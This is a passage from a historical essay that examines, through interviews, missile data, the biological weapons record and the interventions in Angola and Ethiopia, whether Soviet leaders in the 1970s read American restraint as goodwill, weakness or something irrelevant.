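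Danilevich, whom the other generals regarded as perhaps the most credible authority on the General Staff's thinking, gave a quite different account. He recalled that, despite all the propaganda, officers on the General Staff "did not really believe that you would attack", although there were some frightening moments. Akhromeev's evidence is also mixed. In OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, an earlier version of the interview record, he said that there had been no very great danger of war between 1970 and 1987, but that he had distrusted American intentions until 1988, when he met the American Joint Chiefs of Staff and found them thoughtful and responsible. If he remembered correctly, those conversations ended his distrust, which American restraint in the 1970s had not done.

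The two kinds of testimony fit together if the officers were planning for the worst case. Danilevich said the General Staff started from the question "What if?" because it remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. An officer who plans this way does not need to judge how likely an attack is. Suppose he puts the chance at 30 per cent, and American restraint lowers his estimate to 3 per cent. The worst case is still an attack, so he keeps the same plan. He would change it only if the United States gave up the means of attacking.

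This argument is stronger than the claim that every Soviet officer lived in fear of a first strike, and it does not depend on Marxist doctrine or special hostility to the United States. Danilevich applied the same rule to the friendlier relations of 1992. He said any politician could announce that the two countries were no longer adversaries, but their missiles had not moved. "Where are they aimed at, the moon?" he asked. He also noticed that Washington had reacted coolly when Boris Yeltsin ordered targeting programs removed from Russian missiles, and guessed that the Americans had not believed it.

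### Why the factories kept producing

Hines concluded that Soviet nuclear force building was "relatively unresponsive to U.S. actions and policy pronouncements", mainly because weapons producers dominated procurement. The Defence Ministry was in principle their customer, but after a reorganisation that began in 1965 it faced eight to ten industrial ministries, each formally its equal and better informed about its own products. Brezhnev had risen through the defence industry and promoted people from it, including Leonid Smirnov, a missile-plant director from Dnepropetrovsk, whom he put in charge of the VPK.

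Brezhnev also disliked making enemies. Khrushchev had cancelled projects and even abolished whole classes of weapons, but Brezhnev governed by consensus and avoided decisions that favoured one group over another. General Nikolai Kravets of the rocket forces told Hines that the country was at one point developing twelve ICBMs simultaneously. Burr and Savranskaya cite Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the commission on nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk, among the sources for the claim that industry delivered weapons the armed forces did not want. When people proposed cutting the number of missiles, industrial officials objected that this would cause unemployment, an objection no American president could have met through restraint.

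As defence minister from 1976, Ustinov represented both the buyer and the seller of weapons. Danilevich called him "the client, the contractor, and the customer" and said he often had to compromise with himself, usually in industry's favour. His predecessor, Grechko, had refused weapons that were not ready. General Gelii Batenin, who worked for Akhromeev, told Hines and colleagues that Ustinov fell out with Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, over who should decide the types and numbers of weapons. Ogarkov wanted the armed forces to decide, while Ustinov thought it was a job for the Defence Council and the VPK. By 1982 Ustinov was bypassing Ogarkov and dealing with Ogarkov's deputy, Akhromeev.

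In Hines's account, internal pressures drove the number of Soviet weapons, but improvements in their quality usually followed American ones. The Soviet Union hurried to develop its own MIRVs after the Americans developed theirs. It later copied the Space Shuttle, over the Defence Ministry's objections, because officials wrongly thought the shuttle was a military system.

If Hines is right, the United States practised restraint where it was least likely to affect the Soviet Union. It capped the number of its launchers, but the number of Soviet launchers depended on factories. Meanwhile it went ahead with multiple warheads (MIRVs) and greater accuracy, which Soviet designers were watching and copying. Restraint on MIRVs might have had more effect, but the United States did not try it, so it is impossible to know. Danilevich said the Soviet Union tried to produce everything the Americans had,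 but Soviet designers did not always wait for an American example. He recalled that the Soviet Union designed missile submarines before the United States did.

The Soviet Union also needed forces on its border with China, and American restraint could not have removed that need. Danilevich said that in the late 1960s and early 1970s only that border demanded a significant build-up, and that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West.

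### Doubts about the study

Marshall's doubts about industry's influence are hard to assess. In a September 1995 memorandum, he wrote that Hines had left BDM before finishing the report, but according to Burr and Savranskaya, Marshall did not specify what was incomplete. If Hines was correct, American analysts had been wrong to infer Soviet intentions from the number of Soviet weapons. Marshall's office, whose job was to compare the two arsenals, may not have welcomed that conclusion.

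Danilevich, the study's main source, gives better grounds for doubt. He said that the General Staff had developed most military-technical programmes and that its view had "decisive significance" when the leadership adopted them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Defence Ministry merely approved what industry wanted. But he may have exaggerated the importance of the institution where he spent his career. Hines also reports that industrialists as well as soldiers remembered the military losing many of its arguments with industry, which suggests that the officers' complaint was more than an excuse.

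Tank production shows how hard it is to choose between the two accounts. Hines cites the building of obsolete tanks alongside modern ones as an example of industry keeping its lines open for its own sake. Danilevich, who recalled six types in production at once, gave a military reason. He said planners expected to lose about 20,000 tanks a year in a war while building only 10,000 to 12,000, and thought American industry could expand much faster than theirs, so they decided to build a surplus in advance and keep the old models. Industry may have wanted the orders while the General Staff wanted the tanks, in which case neither had to overrule the other.

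Relying on witnesses' memories also causes problems. Kataev listed the American MX missile among the threats of the mid-1960s. When Hines objected that the programme dated from the 1970s, Kataev replied that Soviet intelligence had reported the name possibly as early as 1963. He also described a "pre-wartime period" in the early 1980s, when Central Committee officials took turns on night duty. Witnesses who lived through that period may have projected some of their fear back onto the decade of détente.

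Hines asked his witnesses about nuclear strategy and weapons, so it is not surprising that they said little about American concessions. Nobody raised the end of the American biological programme, for example, but that is not evidence of what they thought about it. Their testimony can show how officers and weapons makers thought about the nuclear balance, but it was the Politburo that decided to welcome Nixon and to send arms to Angola.

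### Whether Brezhnev shared the fear

Danilevich was the general who remembered Brezhnev trembling at the 1972 command exercise. He said he was standing next to Grechko, who was beside Brezhnev. The exercise was the last of three on the consequences of nuclear war, and it assumed that the United States had struck first with 70 per cent of its strategic arsenal. The briefers predicted that 80 million people would die, the armed forces would shrink to a thousandth of their strength, the country would lose 85 per cent of its industry, and lethal radiation would cover its European part. Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, were "visibly terrified". The exercise included three real launches of missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev asked Grechko several times whether pressing his button would have any real consequences.

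Danilevich gave this account on tape in September 1992. Nearly two years earlier, he had said more vaguely that Brezhnev became agitated during exercises and trembled when he had to decide about nuclear weapons. The two versions agree on the main point, but neither corroborates the other because both come from Danilevich.

Even if the story is true, it does not show that Brezhnev thought the Americans were about to start a nuclear war. The scenario assumed an American attack, but he wanted to know whether his own button would do anything. A leader with this fear had more reason than his officers to value American restraint, because they were preparing to survive a nuclear war and he wanted to avoid one.

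Brezhnev's fear may also have indirectly made American restraint matter less. Danilevich said in 1990 that Brezhnev hated thinking about military questions, so he left them to his defence minister and let him decide what forces the country needed. The political leaders never took part in such an exercise again. The General Staff withheld the summary of its findings as too damaging to morale, and in later studies it adjusted the models to predict less destruction. If this account is right, the man most likely to respond to American restraint had handed over the choice of weapons to people who planned for the worst or represented the factories' interests.

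Brezhnev kept charge of arms control himself. According to Danilevich, the military strongly opposed the decisions made in the SALT negotiations but had to "sign something that our hearts were against". Burr and Savranskaya report that Brezhnev relied heavily for guidance on strategic policy on Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who supported arms control and opposed large investments in missile defence. Danilevich also said that SALT I led the Soviet Union to freeze all its strategic programmes until a serious build-up resumed in 1975–1976. The freeze cannot have been complete, since he dated the Soviet shift to multiple warheads to 1973–1975. Still, his evidence suggests that restraint had a better chance of affecting Soviet policy when it came in a treaty. Brezhnev had to form a view of a treaty because it needed his signature, whereas the United States could close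 Safeguard or cancel the B-1 without anyone in Moscow having to consult him.

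## Did Soviet weapons programmes respond to American restraint?

Weapons programmes have dates and numbers, so they allow a test that doesn't depend on whether Brezhnev meant what he said. Stating beforehand what each reading predicts makes the test fairer.

If Soviet leaders saw American restraint as goodwill, they should have slowed or dropped some weapons programmes in response, at least where they could observe the restraint for themselves. If they saw it as weakness, they should have sped up existing programmes and started new ones soon after American retreats, especially in fields the United States had left. If American restraint was irrelevant, Soviet programmes should have followed an internal timetable, with start dates unrelated to American actions and a pace that stayed the same whether the Americans cut or built weapons.

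It is harder to test whether Soviet leaders saw American restraint as self-serving. A leader who suspected a trick might sign only agreements he could verify, and might cheat where he assumed the Americans were cheating too.

### What each side had

The table lists American figures first and Soviet figures second. The Soviet launcher totals for 1979 are those Moscow supplied for SALT II. The earlier Soviet figures and all the warhead counts are rounded Western estimates, and published counts differ by several hundred.

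| Year | ICBM launchers | Submarine missiles | Strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1,054 / about 600 | 656 / about 100 | about 4,500 / 1,000 |
| 1972 | 1,054 / about 1,500 | 656 / about 500 | about 5,700 / 2,500 |
| 1976 | 1,054 / about 1,500 | 656 / about 800 | about 8,500 / 3,300 |
| 1979 | 1,054 / 1,398 | 656 / 950 | about 9,200 / 5,000 |

In the first two columns, the American numbers stay flat while the Soviet numbers overtake them. In the last column, both sides add warheads throughout, and the American lead grows from about 3,500 in 1967 to about 4,200 in 1979, although the Soviet arsenal grew much faster in proportion.

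Soviet ICBM launchers more than doubled in the five years after the Americans stopped adding to theirs, which counts against the goodwill reading, but the growth then ended. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reconstructs the Soviet missile force from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Central Committee. Kataev's figures, which leave out older missile types, show 1,308 ICBMs in 1971, a dip to 1,166 in 1974 and a level 1,416 from 1976 to 1979. The dip probably reflects silos that were out of service while being rebuilt for new missiles. The Soviet Union had therefore nearly stopped adding ICBM launchers a year before SALT I required it to.

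The pattern for submarine missiles was different. SALT I let the Soviet Union have up to 950 of them if it retired old ICBMs, and it built up to 950 and stopped there. Its land and submarine launchers totalled 2,348 in 1979, within about ten of its total under the 1972 agreement. The Soviet government would hardly have come so close by accident if it had been ignoring the treaty. But it was responding to a ceiling it had agreed to, and the American decision of 1967 had produced no similar response.

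### What Harold Brown said

Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, gave the best-known verdict on the Soviet response. People usually quote it as roughly "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". *Engineer Memoirs*, an American army oral history, has a stronger version, in which the Soviets respond to American cuts by building "even more".

In *Department of Defense Annual Report Fiscal Year 1980*, submitted to Congress in January 1979, Brown (1979) wrote that Soviet military developments had been "substantially insensitive" to the size of American and allied programmes for more than a decade. He wrote that Soviet budgets had risen when American budgets rose, and that "as our defense budgets have gone down, their defense budgets have increased again". He also wrote that the Soviet navy had grown as the American navy shrank, and that Soviet forces in Eastern Europe had expanded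 in the late 1960s as American forces in Western Europe declined. He found no historical evidence that the Soviets would reciprocate restraint, "except where specific and verifiable arms control agreements are negotiated".

The popular version leaves out that exception, which matters a good deal because Brown was about to ask the Senate to accept SALT II. He was also using the report to defend a budget with 3.1 per cent real growth, so he had no reason to look for Soviet restraint.

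The oral history's wording also changes "insensitive" to "even more", which is a different claim. American restraint was irrelevant if the Soviets built at the same rate whatever the Americans did, but it may have encouraged them if they built faster when the Americans cut. Brown suggested that the Soviets might be compensating for their failure to compete in other fields, that the military-industrial establishment had great influence, and that Moscow feared NATO and China. He thought all three played a part, and did not offer American weakness as a cause. He also noticed that Soviet defence spending had grown roughly in step with the Soviet economy. When Hines interviewed him in 1991, Brown seemed to attribute the continued building to a sense in Moscow that it could never have enough weapons to offset the West's growing advantage in quality.

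### When the missiles began

Brown compares totals, which cannot show what prompted a decision. The start dates of individual missile programmes are more useful. The dates below are Podvig's, except for the SS-20 entry, and the missiles are listed by their Western names.

| Missile | Development began | In service | American position at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 1969 | 1974 | Launchers capped for two years; first multiple-warhead flight tests in 1968 |
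| SS-17 and SS-19 | 1970 | 1975 | First multiple-warhead missiles entering service |
| SS-20 | 1973 | 1976 | No comparable missile based in Europe for several years |
| Improved SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 | 1976 | 1979 | Multiple-warhead ICBM force complete; defence spending at its low |
| SS-25 (mobile) | 1977 | 1985 | More accurate warheads on the way |

Design work on the SS-18 and SS-19, the missiles that most alarmed Team B in 1976, began in 1969 and 1970. SALT I, the fall of Saigon, the closure of Safeguard and the vote on Angola all came later, so none of them can have prompted it. If Moscow was responding to perceived American weakness, it must have been reacting to the launcher cap of 1967 or have already seen in 1969 where Vietnam was leading. Both are possible, but American MIRVs (multiple independently aimed warheads on a single missile) are a much more obvious cause. The United States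 had flight-tested them in 1968, and the SS-18 and SS-19 were among the first Soviet ICBMs to carry them.

A debate inside the Soviet system, which participants called the "small civil war", explains the rest. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, soldiers, industrialists and politicians argued over whether to keep the vulnerable missiles of the 1960s, which were of little use unless the Soviet Union fired first, or to build a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. They settled on missiles with multiple warheads in hardened silos. According to Podvig, they chose three different missiles largely to satisfy the design bureaus and save money on converting silos.

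The 1976 decisions fit better with the view that Soviet leaders read American restraint as weakness. The Soviet Union began developing improved versions of all three missiles that year, when American spending reached its lowest point and the year after the Senate's vote on Angola. But design bureaus normally start on an improved model once the first enters service, and all three missiles had just done so. The upgrades were also modest. Most of the work went into guidance and the section of the missile that releases the warheads, and the missile frames hardly changed.

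### The SS-20

The SS-20 was a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, enough to reach all of Western Europe from Soviet territory but short enough to escape the SALT limits. Moscow approved its development in 1973 and began deploying it in 1976. The United States had kept no missile of comparable range in Europe since the 1960s, so this looks like a clear case of Soviet expansion in a field the Americans had left. Brown listed it as a case of Soviet theatre nuclear forces growing while American ones stood still.

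Soviet planners had other reasons for the SS-20, however. It replaced two liquid-fuelled missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, that dated from around 1960 and were slow to fire and easy to hit. No treaty covered the nuclear weapons of Britain, France and China, or the American aircraft based around the Soviet Union, which Soviet negotiators had tried and failed to bring into SALT. As they saw it, the United States had not given up regional nuclear forces, because it was using bombers in that role.

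The SS-20 also let its designers reuse earlier work. They built it around two stages of the SS-16, a mobile ICBM begun in 1969. Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union planned to deploy about 260 SS-16s, but found the missile unsatisfactory and agreed in the SALT II talks to give it up.

The Soviet military seems to have developed part of its case for the SS-20 after the leadership approved the missile in 1973. General Batenin, Akhromeev's former assistant, told Hines that the weapon let strategists think about a fast conventional offensive across the whole depth of Europe, "under the roof of the SS-20". NATO would hesitate to use nuclear weapons against the advance because the Soviets could retaliate with SS-20s. Batenin dated this thinking to the late 1970s, under Ogarkov. His account does not explain why the leadership approved the missile, but it suggests that the General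 Staff was finding uses for a weapon it had already been given.

### What the missiles were for

American critics inferred Soviet intentions from the scale of the build-up. In the late 1970s they warned of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when Soviet missiles could destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs in their silos. If Soviet leaders had been racing towards this capability to gain superiority while the Americans held back, that would be strong evidence that they read restraint as weakness.

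Kataev's papers contradict this. American intelligence first put the average miss of the new missiles at about 470 metres, and after Team B's intervention at about 400. The Soviet figures for the original SS-18 and SS-19 were 700 and 650. By the inverse-square rule for hardened targets, an estimate of 400 metres for a missile that really misses by 700 overstates its effectiveness about threefold:

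(700 / 400)² ≈ 3.1

For the improved versions of the missiles, the Americans assumed an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners assumed 350 to 400. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force only just reached the silo-killing capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

The Americans also overestimated the hardness of Soviet silos. They estimated that the silos could withstand blast pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch, and sometimes 15,000 or more, but the best could withstand only 1,500. In 1979 about 40 per cent of Soviet silos could withstand 150 or less.

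The Soviet Union spent heavily on surviving an attack. Its engineers designed guidance systems that would let a missile launch within three minutes of a strike on its silo. From 1977 they ran underground nuclear tests to find out which electronic parts radiation would disable. They worked on mobile missiles despite repeated failures. But they shelved a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy, after testing it from 1978 to 1980. That would be surprising if the government wanted a first strike.

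Podvig's evidence is stronger on Soviet capability than on motive. Much of it comes from one official's papers, and Podvig concedes that the Soviet Union's reasons for improving the quality of its missiles are harder to judge than the number it had. Soviet leaders could have wanted superiority and failed to build it. Hines agrees with Podvig about the power of the arms industry, but wrote that the Brezhnev Politburo was "striving for strategic superiority". Neither Hines nor Podvig thinks American restraint would have changed much.

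The planned size of the force is the best evidence for that view. During the "small civil war", planners set a target of 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s, which they meant to hold for the rest of the decade. They changed the mix of missiles several times but kept the total the same, while the Americans signed two treaties, lost a war, and cut their budget and then raised it. American analysts who did not know about the target saw only growth. In 1974 their high projection was 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, and in 1981–82 they still expected about 10,000 by 1988 if Moscow ignored SALT II.

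Podvig found one case where a treaty may have made a difference. Before SALT II, Soviet designers considered versions of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads and of the SS-19 with 18. The treaty banned adding warheads to existing missiles, and the designs went no further. But he thinks the designers may simply have realised that such missiles were impractical.

"Insensitive" is still too strong a word, because Soviet programmes did respond to American missiles. The MIRVs, the harder silos and the move to mobile launchers all make sense as answers to more accurate American warheads. Soviet leaders reacted much more to the weapons the United States built than to its restraint.

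### The slowdown that nobody noticed

In January 1979 Brown wrote that the upward trend in Soviet defence spending "shows every sign of continuing", at 4 to 5 per cent a year in roubles. In its estimate of the previous May, the CIA had also expected Moscow to continue the programmes of the past ten years. The trend they described had probably already ended. In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet defence spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976, and that weapons purchases had hardly grown.

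Such figures are uncertain because Soviet military spending was hard to measure. Walsh's *Expenditure Debate* explains why: nobody knew what a rouble was worth in dollars, the military effort was spread across many ministries, and the state kept everything secret. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent, mainly because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost more than it thought. It had not discovered any more weapons. Even when purchases were flat, the factories delivered large numbers of missiles and tanks every year.

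If Soviet procurement really did level off in 1976, that is stronger evidence than anything in Podvig against the view that Soviet leaders saw American restraint as weakness and armed in response. The Americans had just abandoned Saigon and Angola, closed Safeguard and let their defence budget fall to its low point. A leadership that armed in response to weakness should have accelerated procurement.

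The slowdown could have been a response to American restraint. The timing fits, and in January 1977 Brezhnev said in a speech at Tula that the Soviet Union was not seeking superiority. Some Western economists thought the leadership had deliberately chosen to slow down once it had parity. Others pointed to faltering economic growth and to railways and steel mills that could not keep up, or to new weapons that were more complicated and arrived late. Podvig's dates suggest that the big purchases for the first wave of new missiles may also have been tailing off as deployment neared completion in 1978–79.

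The years after 1976 help to decide between these explanations. American defence spending began to rise again in fiscal 1977 and rose steeply after 1980. If the Soviets had been holding back because the Americans were, their purchases should then have risen too. On the CIA's figures, they stayed roughly flat into the early 1980s. The slowdown therefore seems to have had mainly domestic causes and little to do with American restraint.

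### Biological weapons

Missiles are an imperfect test because the United States held back on some and pressed ahead with others. It gave up biological weapons entirely. Nixon announced the ban in November 1969 and extended it to toxins in February 1970, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks. Part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the programme, became a cancer laboratory.

In public, Moscow followed the American example. Soviet diplomats had insisted for years that any treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons. They dropped this demand in March 1971, and in April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents except in types and quantities justified by peaceful or protective purposes. In 1975, as the convention came into force, the Soviet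 government declared that it had no biological weapons. An observer with only the diplomatic record would consider this the decade's best evidence for goodwill, because Moscow matched an American sacrifice within three years.

But the Soviet Union was expanding its programme at the time. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, mostly at military institutes. In 1973–74 the leadership created Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made vaccines and medicines, and used it as cover for a second network of laboratories and factories. Its scientists worked on bacteria at Obolensk, near Moscow, and on viruses at Koltsovo, in Siberia. Including the military institutes, the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people in the city. The authorities blamed contaminated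 meat, and Boris Yeltsin did not admit the truth until 1992.

The fullest account is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed people who had worked in the programme. They describe a widespread assumption among Soviet officials that the Americans had hidden the work better instead of stopping it. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, described the same disbelief in his memoirs. He changed his mind only in December 1991, twenty-two years after Nixon's announcement, when he toured the old American sites as a Soviet inspector and found no programme.

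The disbelief was not absurd. A government can hide biological work in an ordinary laboratory, so a cheating America would have found it almost as easy as an honest one to make the announcement. Suppose a Soviet official in 1969 thought the chances were even, and expected an honest America to renounce the weapons for certain and a dishonest one to do so nine times in ten. Bayes' rule raises his belief in American honesty only to about 53 per cent:

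0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

The announcement was a real sacrifice, but Moscow could not treat it as credible evidence of American intentions, because it had no way to see what the United States had given up. The convention also provided for no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto.

American agencies may have made matters worse. During the 1960s the FBI and the army used a double agent, Sergeant Joseph Cassidy, to feed Soviet military intelligence false information about American nerve gas. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had also used double agents to persuade Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas consider this possibility too. If Garthoff was right, one part of the American government was encouraging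 the Soviets to disbelieve what the president had truthfully told them. But no published Soviet document shows that the false reports reached the Politburo or affected its decision. Moscow did get one piece of genuine evidence, but only after Biopreparat already existed. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that someone at the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders.

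A scientist who spent his career breaking a treaty also has good reason to say afterwards that he thought the other side was breaking it. Soviet biologists had a motive for weapons work whether or not the Americans were honest. Their field had fallen badly behind after the state suppressed genetics for decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist and a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that the new molecular biology had military uses, and the leadership funded it. This resembles the story of the missile designers, with scientists in place of factory directors.

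It is also possible that some Soviet leaders believed Nixon and saw a chance to be the only side with biological weapons. The timing fits this explanation, which is a version of the weakness reading. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not settle the matter because historians have never seen the records of the decision. The evidence is fairly firm, however, that the renunciation did not lead Moscow to give anything up.

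### The ABM Treaty

Missile defence turned out differently. The ABM Treaty limited launchers and large radars, which take years to build and are visible in satellite photographs. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, so Soviet leaders could check American compliance without having to trust Nixon.

The Soviet Union largely kept to the ABM Treaty. It had 64 interceptor launchers around Moscow, where the treaty allowed 100, and never built a nationwide defence. In 1991 Brown told Hines that the Soviets had signed, despite their interest in strategic defence, because they accepted parity and did not think they could gain a significant edge. His 1979 remark about verifiable agreements fits this case well.

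The main Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty was a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, which the Soviet Union began building in the late 1970s. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. Soviet officials later explained that a legal site farther north would have cost much more. American satellites found the radar in 1983, and Washington protested for six years before the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in 1989. The Soviets then took it down. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, was a far larger breach of a different treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Western governments knew little about it until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

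In missile defence, the United States practised restraint both jointly and alone. In 1972 it agreed to a limit with the Soviet Union, and Moscow stayed within the limit on launchers. In 1976 the United States closed Safeguard on its own, but Moscow kept its interceptors and later rebuilt its own system. Moscow's compliance with the 1972 limit does not prove that it trusted the Americans, since it also doubted whether missile defences would work.

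## Did American retreats encourage Soviet intervention abroad?

Interventions abroad are a fairer test than the missile force of whether Soviet leaders saw American restraint as weakness. Soviet planners set the size of the missile force years ahead, so American retreats had little chance of changing it. The leadership decided on interventions in weeks and had to consider how Washington would respond. If Soviet leaders saw restraint as weakness, they should have intervened after American retreats, and someone in Moscow should be on record arguing that the Americans would not respond. If they valued American goodwill, they should have held back when an intervention put it at risk. If American restraint made no difference, their discussions should have been mostly about local allies, borders and China.

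### Angola, 1974–1976

Soviet interest in southern Africa predated the American retreats. Odd Arne Westad's *Moscow and the Angolan Crisis, 1974-1976*, which draws on Soviet party files, dates it to the summer and autumn of 1970, when Brezhnev backed a KGB strategy for a more active policy there. The KGB argued that Portugal's colonial army was suffering setbacks, that Nixon had sided with Portugal, and that China was courting the same liberation movements. Andropov added that Western experts expected no "broad offensive" from Moscow in Africa, which he thought was itself a good reason to do more. He saw an opportunity in Western complacency five years before Saigon fell.

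In Angola, Moscow supported Agostinho Neto, who led the left-wing MPLA, but nearly gave up on him. In March 1974 the Soviet ambassador in neighbouring Congo reported that the MPLA had practically stopped functioning. A month later, officers in Lisbon overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship, and Angola was suddenly on its way to independence. By December Moscow had a plan to send Neto heavy weapons. His two rivals were the FNLA, which had help from Zaire, China and the CIA, and UNITA, which later fought alongside South African troops. In the summer of 1975, Soviet experts doubted that the United States would intervene on a large scale, and Westad reports that China worried them more.

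On 15 August 1975, three and a half months after the fall of Saigon, Fidel Castro asked Brezhnev for transport and staff officers for a Cuban force in Angola. Brezhnev refused. According to Westad, the Soviet leaders feared that the operation would damage détente and expected Ford to treat Cuban soldiers as Soviet proxies. They also thought African governments would object, and they were not sure the military situation called for troops. Even the KGB, which had devised the African strategy, warned about the effect on relations with Washington. This caution suggests that Vietnam had not convinced Soviet leaders that the United States would tolerate such interventions.

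On 14 October, South Africa sent a column into Angola to stop the MPLA from winning. *Myth and Geopolitics from Below* (Miller 2017) describes the result as a military stalemate and a political disaster, because other governments condemned South Africa for interfering in black Africa. President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania had warned Moscow against direct involvement, but on 3 November he told the Soviet ambassador that the invasion had made outside help for the MPLA necessary.

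Westad finds that Moscow decided in the third week of October to assist the Cubans as soon as Angola became independent. The International Department regarded the invasion as a joint American and South African effort. Andropov believed the Americans had a long-term plan to equip mercenaries and other troops and send them into Angola. These reports exaggerated what Washington was doing, but they are the best available evidence of what Soviet officials thought. When those officials changed their minds, they believed American involvement was growing.

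| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April 1975 | Saigon falls |
| Mid-July | Ford authorises a large covert operation against the MPLA |
| 15 August | Castro asks for Soviet help with a Cuban force, and Brezhnev refuses |
| 14 October | A South African column enters Angola |
| Third week of October | Moscow decides to help the Cubans after independence |
| 4 November | Havana decides to send combat troops |
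| 11 November | Angola becomes independent |
| 19 December | The US Senate votes to end covert aid |
| 9 January 1976 | The first Soviet airliner carrying Cuban troops leaves Havana |

The date of Moscow's decision comes from Westad, and the two dates for Cuban troops come from Piero Gleijeses's *Havana's Policy in Africa, 1959-76*. Gleijeses obtained more than 3,000 pages from closed Cuban archives. These documents show that Cuba moved slowly at first, then did more than anyone had asked. In August Neto asked for about a hundred military instructors, and Cuba sent 480. When the MPLA asked for troops in November, Cuba agreed at once and flew the first 158 men out on its own aircraft.

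Soviet memoirs support this account. Dobrynin wrote that the Cubans acted "on their own initiative and without consulting us". Kornienko, then a senior Foreign Ministry official, recalled that he learned about the flights from the Soviet ambassador in Guinea, where the planes were due to refuel, and that Gromyko, Andropov and Grechko had not known either. Castro had told Brezhnev in August that he wanted to send troops, so the three men can hardly have been surprised that he wanted to, but he may well not have told Moscow when he would do it.

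Gleijeses and Westad disagree about the Soviet role in Cuba's intervention in Angola. Westad writes that Cuban combat troops began arriving in late September, some on Soviet planes, and that the Soviet Union had moved more than 12,000 of them by mid-January. Gleijeses finds that Cuba sent only instructors before November and that the Soviet Union did not transport Cuban troops until January. His evidence on the troops looks stronger because much of it consists of records from the operation itself, although Cuban officials chose what he could copy and had good reason to play down Moscow's role. Soviet diplomats in Luanda had reason to play up that role, and their reports to Moscow express satisfaction at how well the Cubans had deferred to them.

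Havana decided to send troops six weeks before the Senate vote, so the vote did not cause the Cuban intervention. Whether it influenced Moscow depends on which historian's dates are right. Westad writes that Soviet leaders committed themselves to the Cuban operation well before the vote. Gleijeses's evidence indicates that the Cubans sought Soviet help with transport only in late December and got it in early January, so the vote could have made Moscow more willing to agree. Kissinger told senators in January 1976 that the Soviet airlift had stopped in December after an American protest and resumed after they voted. If he was right, this is the clearest case of Moscow watching for American resistance and pressing on when there was none. But Kissinger was blaming Congress at the time, and Westad, who drew on Soviet files, mentions no pause.

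Gleijeses has another explanation for the Soviet airliners that appeared in January. Cuba's planes refuelled in Barbados until 17 December, when Barbados withdrew permission under American pressure. After using Guyana and the Azores for a time, the Cubans got longer-range aircraft from Moscow, so in this instance American pressure drew the Soviet Union further in.

The Senate vote had a clearer effect on South Africa. Its troops had met heavy resistance in December, and History News Network dates the order to fall back to 27 December, eight days after the vote. Westad attributes the withdrawal both to that resistance and to the vote, because South Africa did not want to be left fighting without the United States.

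Westad reports that the main conclusion Soviet officials drew after the war was won was that the United States could be beaten in local conflicts under certain circumstances. The Soviet navy and air force had to deliver supplies at short notice, and Moscow had to be able to direct its allies, as it felt it had failed to do with the Vietnamese. These officials seem to have attributed the victory to their own competence at least as much as to American reluctance.

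Westad nevertheless thinks American reluctance mattered. He writes that the Soviet leadership was "very much aware" of the opportunities that the American mood after Vietnam gave it, and that it would probably have been much less inclined to intervene if it had expected Washington to respond in force. The second claim is counterfactual but hard to dispute, since an American division in Luanda would have made Brezhnev think again. Still, nobody in the deliberations Westad describes from August and October 1975 argues that the Americans had lost their nerve, although the participants say plenty about what the Americans might do.

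### Ethiopia, 1977–1978

In July 1977 Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia with a largely Somali population. Somalia was an established Soviet ally that gave the Soviet navy a base at Berbera. Ethiopia had been an American client for decades, but its new military ruler, Mengistu Haile Mariam, had turned to the Soviet Union, and Carter had cut military aid over Mengistu's human rights record. Moscow tried to keep both countries as allies. In November Somalia expelled its Soviet advisers. The Soviet Union then began a large airlift to Ethiopia, and more than 10,000 Cuban troops arrived.

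Castro had urged something of the kind in April 1977. Fresh from a tour of Africa, he told the East German leader Erich Honecker that "we can inflict a severe defeat" on imperialism there, and that they had to do something for Mengistu. The East German record, printed alongside Gleijeses's article, also shows that he was cautious about Zaire, an American ally that rebels based in Angola had just invaded. He wanted Cuba to stay out so as not to give the United States "an excuse to intervene". He was optimistic about Africa as a whole but still judged the likely American response country by country.

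The Americans had little reason to fight in the Ogaden. Somalia was the aggressor, and most African governments supported Ethiopia's borders because they feared for their own. Washington had hinted at selling arms to Somalia in the summer of 1977, then withdrew the offer once it was clear that Somalia had invaded. A Soviet official could therefore expect the United States to stay out even if he didn't believe it was in decline.

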